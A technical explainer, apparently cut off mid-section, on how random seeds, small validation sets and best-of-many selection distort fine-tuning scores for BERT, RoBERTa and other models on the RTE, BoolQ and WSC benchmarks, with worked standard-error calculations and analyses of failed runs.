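# Fine-tuning instability and validation-set overfitting on small language-understanding benchmarks

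## RTE, BoolQ and WSC, and how models are tuned and scored on them

Fine-tuning is the further training of a pretrained language model on labelled examples of one task, such as answering yes-or-no questions. Researchers usually judge the result by its accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Several widely used benchmarks are small, including RTE, BoolQ and WSC, three English language-understanding tasks with between 554 and 9,427 training examples. RTE and WSC each have fewer than 300 examples for choosing among the trained models. With so few examples, a score can move by several points when only the random numbers used in training change. If a researcher trains many models and publishes the best score, that score will partly reflect luck.

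### How fine-tuning works

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) set the pattern that most later work follows. Google's model first learned by filling in hidden words in about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. This pretraining took four days on 64 specialised chips for the larger of the model's two versions. Fine-tuning took at most an hour on a single cloud machine with the same type of chip, or a few hours on a graphics card. This difference in computing time explains much of what came later, because few groups can repeat the pretraining but almost anyone can repeat the fine-tuning twenty times and keep the best model.

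The input starts with a special marker, followed by the text. If the task has two texts, such as a passage and a question, they go in one after the other. The network turns every position into a vector, and the vector at the marker, C, serves as a summary of the whole input. Fine-tuning adds one new output layer, a matrix W with a row for each possible answer. The product CWᵀ gives one score per answer, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. Each update slightly shifts all the weights, including the pretrained ones, in the direction that lowers this loss.

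On a task with two possible answers, the new layer has only 2,048 weights in the large version of BERT, which has 340 million in all (Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues, 2020, *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*). The pretrained weights start from the same values in every trial, while the new ones are drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02. The training program also shuffles the order of the examples. The random seed determines both the new weights and the order, so two trials with identical settings but different seeds start from slightly different weights and process the examples in a different order.

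The settings that a researcher chooses beforehand are the hyperparameters. Three matter most here:

- the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights;
- the batch size, the number of examples that go into one update;
- the number of epochs, or full passes through the training data.

Devlin and colleagues recommended learning rates of 5e-5, 3e-5 or 2e-5, batch sizes of 16 or 32, and two to four epochs. Because fine-tuning is quick, they thought it reasonable to try all 18 combinations and keep the one that did best on the validation set, the labelled examples set aside for such choices. They also found that results on datasets with more than 100,000 training examples were far less sensitive to these settings than results on small ones. This is unsurprising, because training on a small dataset involves few updates and so leaves little time to recover from a bad start. RTE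 has 2,490 training examples, so three epochs at a batch size of 32 come to only 234 updates.

### The three tasks

All three tasks belong to SuperGLUE, a collection of benchmarks that succeeded GLUE. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) gathered nine existing datasets and averaged a system's results into a single score. Within about a year, the leading system scored 88.4, above the estimated human score of 87.1. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) introduced eight harder tasks in response. RTE appears in both collections with the same data.

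In RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment), a model must decide whether one text implies another. In an invented example, the premise is "Ice closed the harbour on Tuesday, and the ferry company refunded 340 passengers". The hypothesis "Some ferry passengers got their money back" would be labelled "entailment". The hypothesis "The ferry company lost money this year" would be labelled "not entailment", because the premise doesn't establish whether it did. The GLUE version of the dataset combines data from four of the annual RTE competitions, whose texts came from news and Wikipedia. Where a competition had separate labels for contradicted and undecided hypotheses, GLUE merges them into "not entailment".

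BoolQ pairs a yes/no question with a paragraph from Wikipedia. Someone might type "do you have to pay to drive over marrow bridge" into a search engine, and the paragraph might read "Cyclists and pedestrians cross Marrow Bridge free of charge; cars pay a toll at the northern end." The answer is yes. Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) took the questions in *BoolQ* from anonymised Google searches, so the people who wrote them did not know the answers and were not trying to write test items. Annotators then found a paragraph containing the answer and marked the answer as yes or no. When three of the researchers carefully relabelled 110 of these questions, their labels matched the original annotations 90% of the time, so perhaps a tenth of the labels are wrong or debatable.

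WSC (the Winograd Schema Challenge) tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. In SuperGLUE's version, each example marks a pronoun and a noun, and the model decides whether the first refers to the second. In "Priya lent her umbrella to Joan because she had left her own at home", the answer for "she" is true for Joan and false for Priya. If the sentence ended "because she had a spare one", the answers would swap, though nothing in the grammar signals the change. GLUE included a different conversion of the same material, called WNLI. Its validation set reused sentences from the training set with the opposite label, so a model that memorised its training data could score far below chance. SuperGLUE removed the overlap, and results on WNLI and WSC are not comparable.

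| Task | Training examples | Validation examples | Test examples | Majority-class score on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,490 | 277 | 3,000 | 50.3% |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | 3,270 | 3,245 | 62.3% |
| WSC | 554 | 104 | 146 | 65.1% |

For RTE, the size table in the SuperGLUE paper gives 2,500 training, 278 validation and 300 test examples. The first two numbers are approximate. The 300 looks like a misprint, because the paper describes the data as the same as GLUE's, where the test set has about 3,000 examples. *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists the sizes as 2,490, 277 and 3,000.

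The last column is the accuracy obtained by always guessing the most common label. This baseline differs a lot between tasks, so 65% is a respectable start on RTE but no better than constant guessing on WSC. It can also differ between parts of one dataset. Dodge and colleagues put it at 53% on RTE's validation set. The original BERT baseline for SuperGLUE scored 64.3% on the WSC test set, about one question worse than constant guessing. Scores close to the last column can reveal that a model has learned nothing useful. When Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on deliberately mismatched explanations and answers, it scored 50.0% on RTE, 62.2% on BoolQ and 65.1% on WSC, almost exactly the values in that column. Some ordinary trials with correct data also end with such scores, and they count as failed runs.

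### Why the validation set became the test set

Both benchmarks keep their test answers private, so researchers must upload a model's predictions to a website to get a test score. SuperGLUE allows each user two uploads a day and six a month, to limit overfitting to the test data. This protects the test set but makes it impractical for studying how scores vary between trials, since collecting official scores for fifty trials of one model would take more than eight months.

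For the headline results in the original BERT experiments, Devlin and colleagues picked the learning rate on the validation set. Because fine-tuning the large model was "sometimes unstable on small datasets", they also ran several random restarts and kept the one that did best on the validation set. They then uploaded test predictions once for each model size, so the final scores came from separate data. Their comparisons of design choices, however, report validation accuracy, and much later work also reports only validation accuracy and never uploads test predictions. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trace this practice through published papers and code. One of their cases is RoBERTa, Facebook's successor to BERT. The RoBERTa team kept the checkpoint (the saved state of the model) with the highest validation accuracy and reported that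 accuracy as the result.

Recent papers state this practice openly. *EmbBERT* (2025), which presents a language model for devices with under two megabytes of memory, uses the GLUE validation set as its test split and gives the missing labels as the reason. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), which studies how much random seeds affect scores, checks its set-up against published RoBERTa results by "validating and testing on the dev set" ("dev", short for development, means validation). However, the best of many noisy scores tends to be higher than the chosen model's true accuracy. This excess is called selection bias, and readers cannot tell how large it is from the published score.

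Researchers have worked around the missing labels in several ways, each with a drawback. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-Sample BERT Fine-Tuning*, split the validation set in half, using one half for model selection and the other for scoring. For RTE, that leaves only about 138 examples in each half. Samuel (2023), in *Mean BERTs make erratic language teachers*, used the BabyLM benchmark, whose filtered versions of these tasks came with identical validation and test sets. Samuel moved a tenth of the training examples into a new set for model selection and kept the old validation set for the final score. This keeps the final score separate from model selection but reduces training data that was already scarce. Fregonara and colleagues pooled RTE's 2,767 labelled examples and redrew all three sets at random for every repetition. That suits a study of method, but the resulting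 accuracies can't be compared directly with anyone else's.

### Sampling error and seed variance

A published accuracy on one of these tasks carries two separate kinds of noise.

Sampling error comes from the questions. Suppose that a trained model would answer a fraction p of all possible RTE questions correctly. The validation set contains n of them, and another draw of n questions would have given a somewhat different score for exactly the same model. If the questions are independent, the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution with variance np(1 − p). Dividing by n to get a fraction gives the standard error of the accuracy:

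SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

For RTE at 70% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.70 × 0.30 / 277) = 0.0275, or about 2.8 points. About two-thirds of random draws of 277 examples would give an accuracy within one standard error of the true value, and about 95% would fall within two.

| Validation set | Accuracy assumed | Standard error | Two standard errors | Worth of one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
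| RTE (277) | 70% | 2.8 points | ±5.5 | 0.36 points |
| WSC (104) | 65% | 4.7 points | ±9.4 | 0.96 points |
| BoolQ (3,270) | 80% | 0.7 points | ±1.4 | 0.03 points |

So an RTE score of 70% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from the mid-sixties to the mid-seventies. Readers can use the last column to check the decimals in a reported score. *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026) lists a trial in which DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, reached 77.6173% on RTE. That is 215 right answers out of 277, and the nearest possible scores are 77.3% and 78.0%. On WSC, a one-point gain means one more right answer. The same DeBERTa trial had 100% accuracy on its training examples, which is why training accuracy doesn't help in choosing a model.

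Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, tested whether the binomial formula describes real experiments. They retrained models many times on resampled data in three classification problems, including BERT on RTE, and found that the spread of the scores matched the formula reasonably well. They add that correlated mistakes make the true spread wider than the formula gives. This probably applies to WSC, because SuperGLUE's designers kept every version of a sentence within one part of the data, so a validation set can hold several questions about the same sentence, and the 4.7 points are probably an underestimate.

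Scoring on the hidden test sets would help more for RTE than for WSC. The RTE test set has 3,000 questions, which gives a standard error of about 0.8 points at 70% accuracy, much lower than on the validation set. The WSC test set has 146 questions and a standard error of 3.9 points at 65% accuracy, so even an official WSC score is imprecise.

Seed variance comes from training. When a researcher fine-tunes again with the same configuration but a new seed, the resulting model has different weights and makes different mistakes on the same questions. No formula predicts the size of this effect, so measuring it requires training several times.

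Variation between seeds and test-sampling error are easy to confuse, since both appear as a few points of variation in the same score. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned large models to reason in Greek and spent weeks interpreting small differences between training recipes. They then retrained one configuration with three seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points, which was wider than any difference they had been explaining. They put the sampling error of their 1,000-question test at ±3.4 points and concluded that the usual error bar covers the smaller source of noise. The standard formula gives about ±2.6 at that accuracy, which strengthens their conclusion. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret images and video, reaches the opposite conclusion. Its scores had a standard deviation of under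 half a point across three seeds, and it identifies item sampling as the dominant source of uncertainty.

These results are compatible because the seeds in *VANTAGE-Bench* affect only how one finished model produces its answers, under settings that leave almost nothing to chance, whereas Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained a new model for each seed. A small spread across seeds is therefore evidence of stability only in whatever the seeds controlled. Bouthillier and colleagues, who also retrained their models, found that resampling the data was the largest single source of variance in their experiments and that the starting weights generally contributed less than half as much. None of their trials collapsed as one Greek run in three did, losing almost eight points. The largest source of variance depends on the task and on whether some trials fail, so it has to be measured in each case.

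The two sources of noise also have different remedies. Averaging over twenty seeds gives a good estimate of how a configuration performs on these 277 questions, but does not reduce the uncertainty about other questions. A larger validation set reduces the sampling error but does not make training more stable. On a small set, the two sources also partly overlap. Two models with equal true accuracy that make different mistakes will usually get different scores on 277 questions, so part of the spread between seeds comes from the small number of questions. Picking the best seed therefore partly favors the model whose mistakes happen to fall outside the validation set.

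BoolQ has 9,427 training examples, just inside the under-10,000 range in which Zhang and colleagues consider fine-tuning BERT unstable. But its validation set is nearly 12 times the size of RTE's and 31 times the size of WSC's. Trials on BoolQ can therefore vary for the same reasons as trials on the other two, but the larger validation set measures that variation more precisely. A two-point difference between two BoolQ trials very likely reflects a real difference between the models, while the same difference on WSC amounts to two questions.

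### Where the tasks are still in use

These tasks are fairly easy for large current models. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, an ordinary fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B scored above 90% on all three. Researchers still use the tasks, mostly in work on training methods and on small models, because they are familiar, inexpensive and quick to run. Xu and colleagues used them to test an extra training signal built from written explanations, and reported changes for that model of +0.4 points on BoolQ, +0.8 on RTE and −0.4 on WSC. They ran each setting only once, for lack of computing power, so the effect of the method can't be separated from the effect of the seed. *ChunkFT* (2026), a method for fine-tuning all of a model's weights in less memory, includes the same three tasks in its evaluation.

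The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to pretrain models on an amount of text closer to what a child hears, probably uses these tasks most regularly. According to *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), its official 2026 evaluation still fine-tunes every entry on BoolQ, RTE, WSC and four other tasks. Reporting practices vary widely. *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026) gives means and standard deviations over five fine-tuning seeds on all 3,270 BoolQ validation questions. *Beyond Repetition* (2025), a study of how to order and simplify pretraining text, also draws on the BabyLM tasks and selects its models by their highest validation score. It keeps BoolQ and RTE but omits WSC, citing the dataset's small size and differences of 4 to 12 points between seeds.

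## What changing only the random seed does to a score

### Restarting until a trial works

Researchers were training models several times and keeping the best result before anyone had measured how much the results vary. For the baselines published with GLUE, Wang and colleagues trained each model three times and kept the one with the best validation score. Devlin and colleagues restarted BERT-large on the small tasks with a new output layer and a new example order each time. They reported only "several" restarts, but *BAM! Born-Again Multi-Task Networks for Natural Language Understanding* (2019), a study of training one model on many tasks at once, gives the number as ten per task. The BERT-large model that Devlin and colleagues submitted scored 70.1% on RTE's hidden test set.

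In *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*, Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018) tested whether training BERT-large on a large related task before fine-tuning it on a small one makes it more accurate and more reliable. For each small task, they ran 20 trials and reported the best validation score, then ran 80 more before choosing a model for the test server. In their plots, some trials score close to random guessing, but far fewer do so after the extra training.

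Their tables also appear to repeat one experiment by accident. One table covers full training sets, and another covers training sets capped at 5,000 examples. RTE has only 2,490 training examples, so both tables report the best of 20 trials of ordinary BERT-large on the same data. The score is 70.0% in one table and 74.0% in the other, a difference of 11 questions out of 277. If the best of 20 trials can change by four points when the trials are repeated, it is a poor basis for comparing methods that differ by one or two points.

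### 2,100 trials with the same settings

Dodge and colleagues measured the variation directly. They fine-tuned BERT-large repeatedly, always for three epochs with a learning rate of 2e-5 and a batch size of 16. They used one seed for the new output layer's weights and another for the order of the examples, whereas earlier work had used one seed for everything. Besides RTE, they used MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same), CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) and SST-2 (whether a line from a film review is positive). They crossed 25 seeds of each kind, which gave 625 trials per task, except on SST-2, where they crossed only 15 of each because it is much larger, with 67,000 training examples.

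| Task | Trials | Standard deviation | Best validation score | Best of 20 trials in Phang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 625 | 6.9 | 77.3 | 70.0 |
| MRPC | 625 | 6.1 | 91.4 | 90.7 |
| CoLA | 625 | 10.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| SST-2 | 225 | 0.28 | 95.1 | 92.5 (no restarts) |

The RTE and SST-2 scores are accuracies. The MRPC score is the average of accuracy and F1, which combines precision and recall, and the CoLA score is a correlation multiplied by 100.

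On RTE and MRPC, the scores form two clusters, one of failed runs near the majority-class score and one of runs that learned the task. The standard deviation of 6.9 points on RTE therefore depends mainly on how many runs failed and how far they scored below the others. Two successful runs usually differ by much less than that.

Dodge and colleagues concluded that the two seeds contribute about equally to the variation. On RTE, the standard deviation averaged 6.6 points when only the data-order seed changed and 6.7 when only the output-layer seed changed. Both figures are also close to the overall 6.9, so the variation comes mostly from the combination of the two seeds. Fixing either seed removes less than a tenth of the variance, and some of that drop would appear even if the seed had no effect, because small groups tend to show slightly less spread than the whole.

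Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, suggest that different sources of randomness have similar effects because training amplifies any early difference, however small. They trained pairs of networks with every source of randomness held equal, but changed one first-layer weight by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows. This produced about as much variation in the final models as a new seed does. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a similar result for a language model with 300 million weights trained from scratch. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources contributed independently, the last figure would have been about 0.0105. Each estimate comes from only five models, but Bouthillier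 and colleagues, who used 200 seeds per source, also warn against adding the contributions together. So fixing the output layer's starting weights while letting the data order vary removes almost none of the variation.

Dodge and colleagues also found that failed runs are often recognisable within the first epoch, and suggested starting many trials and abandoning most of them. On MRPC, with computing time for 20 full trials, the best plan was to start 41, train each for 30% of the full run, and finish only the 11 most promising (41 × 0.3 + 11 × 0.7 = 20). The gains over 20 ordinary trials were small but fairly consistent. They again measured success by the best validation score, so the experiment doesn't show whether the plan finds better models or only produces more chances of a lucky score.

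### How much of the seven-point gain is real

The headline result on RTE was 77.3%, against 70.4% in earlier work with the same model. Changing only the seeds produced 19 more correct answers. Dodge and colleagues presented this as a substantial improvement in performance and as a warning that comparisons based on reported scores can mislead, and the second claim is better supported.

The seven-point gain is the difference between the best of 625 trials and a typical one. Dodge and colleagues took the 70.4 from the results table in *RoBERTa* (2019), which attributes it to BERT's developers. *XLNet* (2019), which introduced another successor to BERT, attributes the same score to *BAM!*. All eight of BERT's scores in the RoBERTa table match those in *BAM!* to the decimal, and in *BAM!* they are medians of at least 20 trials. Compared with another maximum, the 74.0 that Phang and colleagues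 got from one of their batches of 20, the gain is 3.3 points.

The newer models in the same comparison were at the same disadvantage. RoBERTa's 86.6 on RTE is a median of five trials, and XLNet's 85.9, from the final version of its paper, is a median of ten. On MRPC, Dodge and colleagues reported that restarted BERT beat RoBERTa by 91.4 to 90.9, but their 91.4 includes F1, which is usually about three points higher than accuracy on this task, and RoBERTa's 90.9 appears to be accuracy alone.

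The 77.3% model also has no test score. Dodge and colleagues selected it and scored it on the same 277 questions, so part of the 77.3 must be luck. It is possible to estimate how much. Suppose that a share q of all trials answer a particular question correctly. The result of one trial on that question then has variance q(1 − q), and two trials give different answers with probability 2q(1 − q). If mistakes on different questions are independent, equally good models will still have scores that vary over n questions with a standard deviation of

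SD from luck = √( D / 2n )

where D is the share of questions on which two trials disagree. This is smaller than the standard error of 2.8 points given earlier for RTE, because all the trials answer the same questions.

D can be measured directly or estimated from the error rate. Du and Nguyen (2023), in *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned BERT-large on RTE with ten seeds and found that two trials disagreed on 13.8% of the questions on average, which gives a standard deviation of 1.6 points. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, shows that D should equal the error rate if the trials are well calibrated as a group, meaning that "entailment" is the right answer to about 70% of the questions for which 70% of the trials choose it. With an error rate of 30%, the standard deviation would be 2.3 points. The measured disagreement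 is only about half the error rate, so Jordan's condition probably doesn't hold for BERT on RTE, and 1.6 points is likely to be the more accurate figure.

The highest of 625 random draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean. Luck alone would therefore put the best trial about 5 to 7 points above the typical one, and the observed gap was 6.9. This estimate is rough, because failed runs lower it a little by reducing the number of trials that could plausibly score highest, while repeated scoring during training raises it. Dodge and colleagues scored each model ten times per epoch, so the best checkpoint could be chosen from as many as 18,750 scores on the same 277 questions. They recommended frequent scoring because it raised the expected best score, but it would do that even if all the checkpoints were equally good. Luck could explain most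 of the seven-point gap, and perhaps all of it, even if no seed produced an unusually good model.

Phang and colleagues' test results also support this. The best of their first 20 trials of BERT-large with an extra round of training scored 83.4% on RTE's validation set. After 80 more trials, they submitted the model with the best validation score, which must have been at least 83.4%, and it scored 80.1% on the test set. The test questions may be slightly harder, but a drop of at least 3.3 points is about what one would expect from choosing the luckiest of 100 trials.

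Jordan ran the most direct test of whether seeds that score well on the validation set also score well on the test set, using MRPC, where each model could have both scores. For BERT-base, the smaller model, they essentially did not. Out of 1,000 trials, the 15% with the highest validation scores were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. BERT-large's test scores had a standard deviation of 2.24 points, and Jordan estimated that 2.08 points would remain with an unlimited number of test questions. For BERT-base, the figures were 0.80 and 0.21. Jordan concluded that restarting with new seeds makes sense for BERT-large but amounts to overfitting the validation set for BERT-base.

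This supports running a handful of restarts, as Devlin and colleagues did, more than it supports running 625. BERT-large's test accuracy varied by more than 15 points in Jordan's experiment, so some trials did very badly. A model that has learned nothing will score badly on both the validation and test sets, which alone could produce much of the correlation. Because Jordan's numbers pool all 1,000 trials, they don't show whether the best of the successful trials are truly better than the rest. A researcher needs only a few restarts to avoid a failed run, and there is little evidence that several hundred more improve anything except the validation score.

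### Are some seeds better than others?

Dodge and colleagues argued that some seeds are consistently better than others. For each task, they compared the seeds with the highest and lowest average scores, once for the seeds that set the output layer's initial weights and once for those that set the order of the training examples. All eight comparisons were statistically significant (p < 0.05).

However, they picked the two extremes after seeing the scores. If 25 averages differ only by chance, the highest and lowest will typically be about 3.9 standard errors apart, and a test that ignores how they were picked will give a p-value of about 0.008. Four of the six results on the small tasks have p-values between 0.003 and 0.011, which is about what chance would produce. Three results are clearly stronger: the output layer on MRPC (p = 0.000002) and on RTE (p = 0.0003), and the example order on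 SST-2 (p = 0.00001).

Dodge and colleagues' most surprising claim was that some starting weights for the output layer work well across tasks. All four tasks have two possible answers, so the same seed gives the output layer the same starting weights in each. Seed 12 ranked first on RTE and CoLA, second on MRPC and third on SST-2. If the rankings were random, the chance that any of the 15 seeds used on all four tasks would do this well is about 1 in 450. They noticed the pattern only after seeing the results, which weakens the evidence, but it is harder to dismiss than most of the p-values.

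Even so, the effect is too small to be very useful. Fixing the output layer reduced the spread on RTE only from 6.9 to 6.6 points. On the small tasks, a seed's average depends heavily on how many of its 25 trials failed, so a good starting layer may simply be one whose trials fail less often. There is also no reason to expect seed 12 to help a different model, or the same model in software that generates random numbers differently.

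### Five seeds on RoBERTa

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, repeated this kind of measurement on 13 tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE. They tested only RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model with 355 million weights, although the paper's full title refers to large language models. They fine-tuned all of the model's weights with the seeds 42, 52, 62, 72 and 82. They left out WSC because they couldn't reproduce its published set-up.

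| | BoolQ | RTE in SuperGLUE | RTE in GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 1e-5 | 2e-5 | 1e-5 |
| Epochs | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Average accuracy | 85.05% | 69.6% | 84.04% |
| Spread across seeds | 0.24 | 18.22 | 0.47 |
| Same answer from two trials | 94.78% | 71.84% | 92.78% |
| Both trials correct | 82.44% | 56.61% | 80.43% |

Zhou and colleagues call the spread "variance", but their formula takes the square root, so these are standard deviations in percentage points. The spread of 18.22 on RTE is more than twice what Dodge and colleagues found with BERT. It is also strange because the study includes two versions of RTE, and the other has one of the smallest spreads.

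Failed runs probably explain this better than the task does, since GLUE and SuperGLUE use the same RTE data. The paper's tables give averages and standard deviations but not the five separate accuracies. A model that always gives the rarer answer scores about 47% on the validation set. If two runs had scored that and the other three about 84%, the average would be 69.2% and the standard deviation 18.1 points. Both are very close to the published values, and the three successful runs would match the average on GLUE. Recall (the share of examples with a given label that the model finds) also had a standard deviation of 38 points, which is hard to get unless some runs gave nearly the same answer to every question.

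The learning rate is the obvious possible cause, because the SuperGLUE trials used twice the rate of the GLUE trials. When Du and Nguyen raised the rate to provoke failures, to 3e-5 for RoBERTa-large and 5e-5 for BERT-large, between 9 and 13 of the 20 runs in each group failed. But Zhou and colleagues did not vary the rate on its own. They also list different data splits for the two versions, with 500 validation examples in one and 277 in the other. Five seeds are also very few for measuring an occasional failure. If a configuration fails one time in five, about a third of five-seed experiments will contain no failures and show a misleadingly small spread. Two failures in one group and none in the other could therefore come from the same underlying failure rate.

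This also explains why training-set size predicted the spread so poorly, with a correlation of only −0.25 across the tasks. CB, with 250 training examples, had a spread of 1.1 points, while MultiRC, with 27,243, had a spread of 12.21. A single failed run could produce a spread that large, because with five seeds the standard deviation depends mostly on whether any run failed.

Zhou and colleagues tested the popular belief that 42 is a lucky seed and found no sign that it, or any other seed they tried, did well on every task. In the settings they list for matching published scores, the seed varies by task: 42, 52 and 72 are used for four tasks each, 62 for one and 82 for none. For RTE, the seed is 52 in GLUE and 72 in SuperGLUE. These results show that choosing a seed by its number is pointless, although five seeds with one trial each couldn't have detected an effect as small as that of Dodge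 and colleagues' seed 12.

Newer models also vary with the seed, and on measures other than accuracy. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes models fine-tuned five times on the same data, then scored for harmful answers. In the most extreme case, the scores of a version of Llama with a billion weights ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds, though some of that range probably comes from randomness in generating the answers. All the fine-tuned models were more harmful than the original, so this variation didn't change the main finding, but it might change which of two datasets appears to do more damage.

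### Comparing answers as well as scores

Trials can produce different models even when the standard deviation of their scores is zero. Du and Nguyen give the example of two models that each score 50% by answering opposite halves of the questions correctly, so they disagree on every question. Du and Nguyen therefore examined six other measures, all on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher means less stable.

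The simplest is pairwise disagreement, the D in the calculation above. With m trials and n questions, it is

D = 2 / ( n m (m − 1) ) × (number of differing answers, summed over all pairs of trials and all questions)

Zhou and colleagues' agreement rate is 1 − D. Fleiss' kappa, originally used for human raters, also compares answers but corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Du and Nguyen subtract it from 1 so that higher values mean more disagreement, as with their other measures. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the probabilities behind the answers, so it is above zero when one model gives "entailment" a probability of 51% and another gives it 95%, even though both answers are the same.

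The other three measures compare the vectors inside the network. Orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates one model's vectors to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. Linear CKA compares which examples each model represents with similar vectors. SVCCA finds directions in which the two sets of vectors are correlated. Du and Nguyen tested whether these measures can distinguish groups of failed runs from groups of successful ones, and dropped SVCCA because it could not do so in the lower layers. In this test, the failed runs had more similar internal vectors than the successful ones because their weights had moved less from the shared pretrained values. A low value on these measures therefore does not prove that training went well.

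They then compared five ways of fine-tuning BERT-large, with ten seeds each, and split the validation set in half to keep selection and scoring separate. On MRPC, Mixout, a method intended to stabilise training, had the lowest standard deviation of the five, at 0.7 points against 1.2 for ordinary fine-tuning. But pairs of Mixout trials disagreed on 8.8% of the questions, against 9.1% for ordinary fine-tuning, which made Mixout the second least stable by this measure. The measures agreed best where trials varied a lot, since a failed run affects all of them. Du and Nguyen advise starting with the standard deviation and adding finer measures if it is low. Another reason to add them is that a standard deviation from ten scores is itself uncertain by about a quarter, while disagreement draws on every question and every pair of trials.

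Zhou and colleagues' other measure, the share of questions that both trials answer correctly, adds less than it seems to. When there are only two possible answers, it follows from the accuracy and the agreement rate:

both correct = accuracy − (1 − agreement) / 2

For BoolQ, the formula gives 85.05 − 2.61 = 82.44, which exactly matches the published value. The paper's MRPC figures contain an error. It reports 90.34% accuracy, 92.21% agreement and both trials correct on only 52.33% of questions, and concludes that consistent answers are not always accurate. The formula gives 86.4% for the last figure, and two models that are each right 90% of the time must both be right on at least 80% of the questions. For the SuperGLUE version of RTE, the formula is off by about a point, so those numbers are best treated as approximate.

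The disagreement rate can also show whether a small spread between seeds reflects a real difference between the models. On BoolQ, two RoBERTa trials gave different answers to 5.2% of the questions. With the 1,886 validation questions that Zhou and colleagues list (the official set has 3,270), chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about √(0.0522 / 3,772), or 0.37 points. The observed standard deviation was 0.24. These scores give no evidence that the five models differed in accuracy, or that choosing the best of them would have gained anything.

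## Why some fine-tuning runs fail, and how to prevent it

When scores on a small task vary by ten points or more, failed runs usually account for most of the spread. Early papers offered two explanations for these failures: a few thousand examples are too few for a model with hundreds of millions of weights, or the model suffers catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns a second task loses what it learned from the first. In *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) tested and rejected both explanations, and traced the failures to the early steps of training. Zhang and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion at the same time. Both groups found that BERT's developers had left a step out of the optimizer, the algorithm that uses each batch of examples to update the weights.

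### Too few examples or too few steps?

Researchers usually fix the number of epochs, so a smaller dataset also means fewer updates. To separate the effect of dataset size from that of the number of updates, Mosbach and colleagues drew 1,000 training examples each from CoLA, MRPC and QNLI (whether a sentence contains the answer to a question) and fine-tuned BERT-large on each sample with 25 seeds. After three epochs, many more runs had failed than on the full datasets. They then trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many steps as three epochs on the full data would take, which for QNLI meant more than 300 passes through the sample. No run failed on MRPC or QNLI and only one failed on CoLA, about as many as with the full data.

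They repeated the test on SciTail, an entailment task built from science questions, and gave the numbers:

| SciTail training data | Epochs | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 23,596 examples | 3 | 95.1% | 0.4 | 96.0% |
| 1,000 examples | 3 | 69.8% | 17.9 | 89.4% |
| 1,000 examples | 71 | 87.5% | 0.9 | 89.1% |

The best runs in the last two rows are almost equal, so the extra steps helped mainly by preventing failures. The remaining gap of 7.6 points between the first and last rows is due to having less data. With three fixed epochs, a small dataset does lead to failures, because it reduces the number of training steps. Mosbach and colleagues therefore went slightly too far in concluding that dataset size has no causal role in instability, but researchers can still prevent these failures by training for more steps, without collecting more data.

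### Forgetting as a result of failure

The forgetting explanation had already led Lee, Cho and Kang (2019) to propose, in *Mixout*, a way to keep the weights close to their pretrained values during fine-tuning. They tested its effect on forgetting with a small network for recognising handwritten digits, then showed that it reduced failures in BERT-large.

Mosbach and colleagues looked for forgetting in BERT by measuring how well models from three failed and three successful RTE runs could still fill in hidden words in Wikipedia text. The failed models had become much worse at it. The researchers then restored the pretrained weights one layer at a time, starting from the top of BERT's 24 layers. Restoring about ten layers was often enough to recover the ability, so the damage was in the upper part of the network. The successful models showed the same pattern but had lost much less of the ability.

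Forgetting normally happens because new learning overwrites old learning, but the failed runs had learned nothing new. Their training loss stayed close to ln 2, or about 0.69, the loss of a model that gives each of the two answers a probability of 50%. Mosbach and colleagues therefore argued that failed training causes the forgetting, not the reverse. Six models are a small sample, but a result from Lee and colleagues supports this argument. If drifting away from the pretrained weights caused the failures, a penalty on that drift should reliably help. Lee and colleagues tried four strengths of such a penalty on RTE. The average scores over 20 trials ranged from 51.5% to 57.0%, compared with 56.5% for ordinary fine-tuning.

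A researcher can also recognise a failed run from its flat training loss, without looking at the validation set.

### Vanishing gradients

The gradient of a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Training computes gradients backwards, from the output layer down to the input, and each layer's gradient depends on those of the layers above it. If the gradients shrink on the way down, they provide almost no information about how to adjust the lower layers to reduce the loss.

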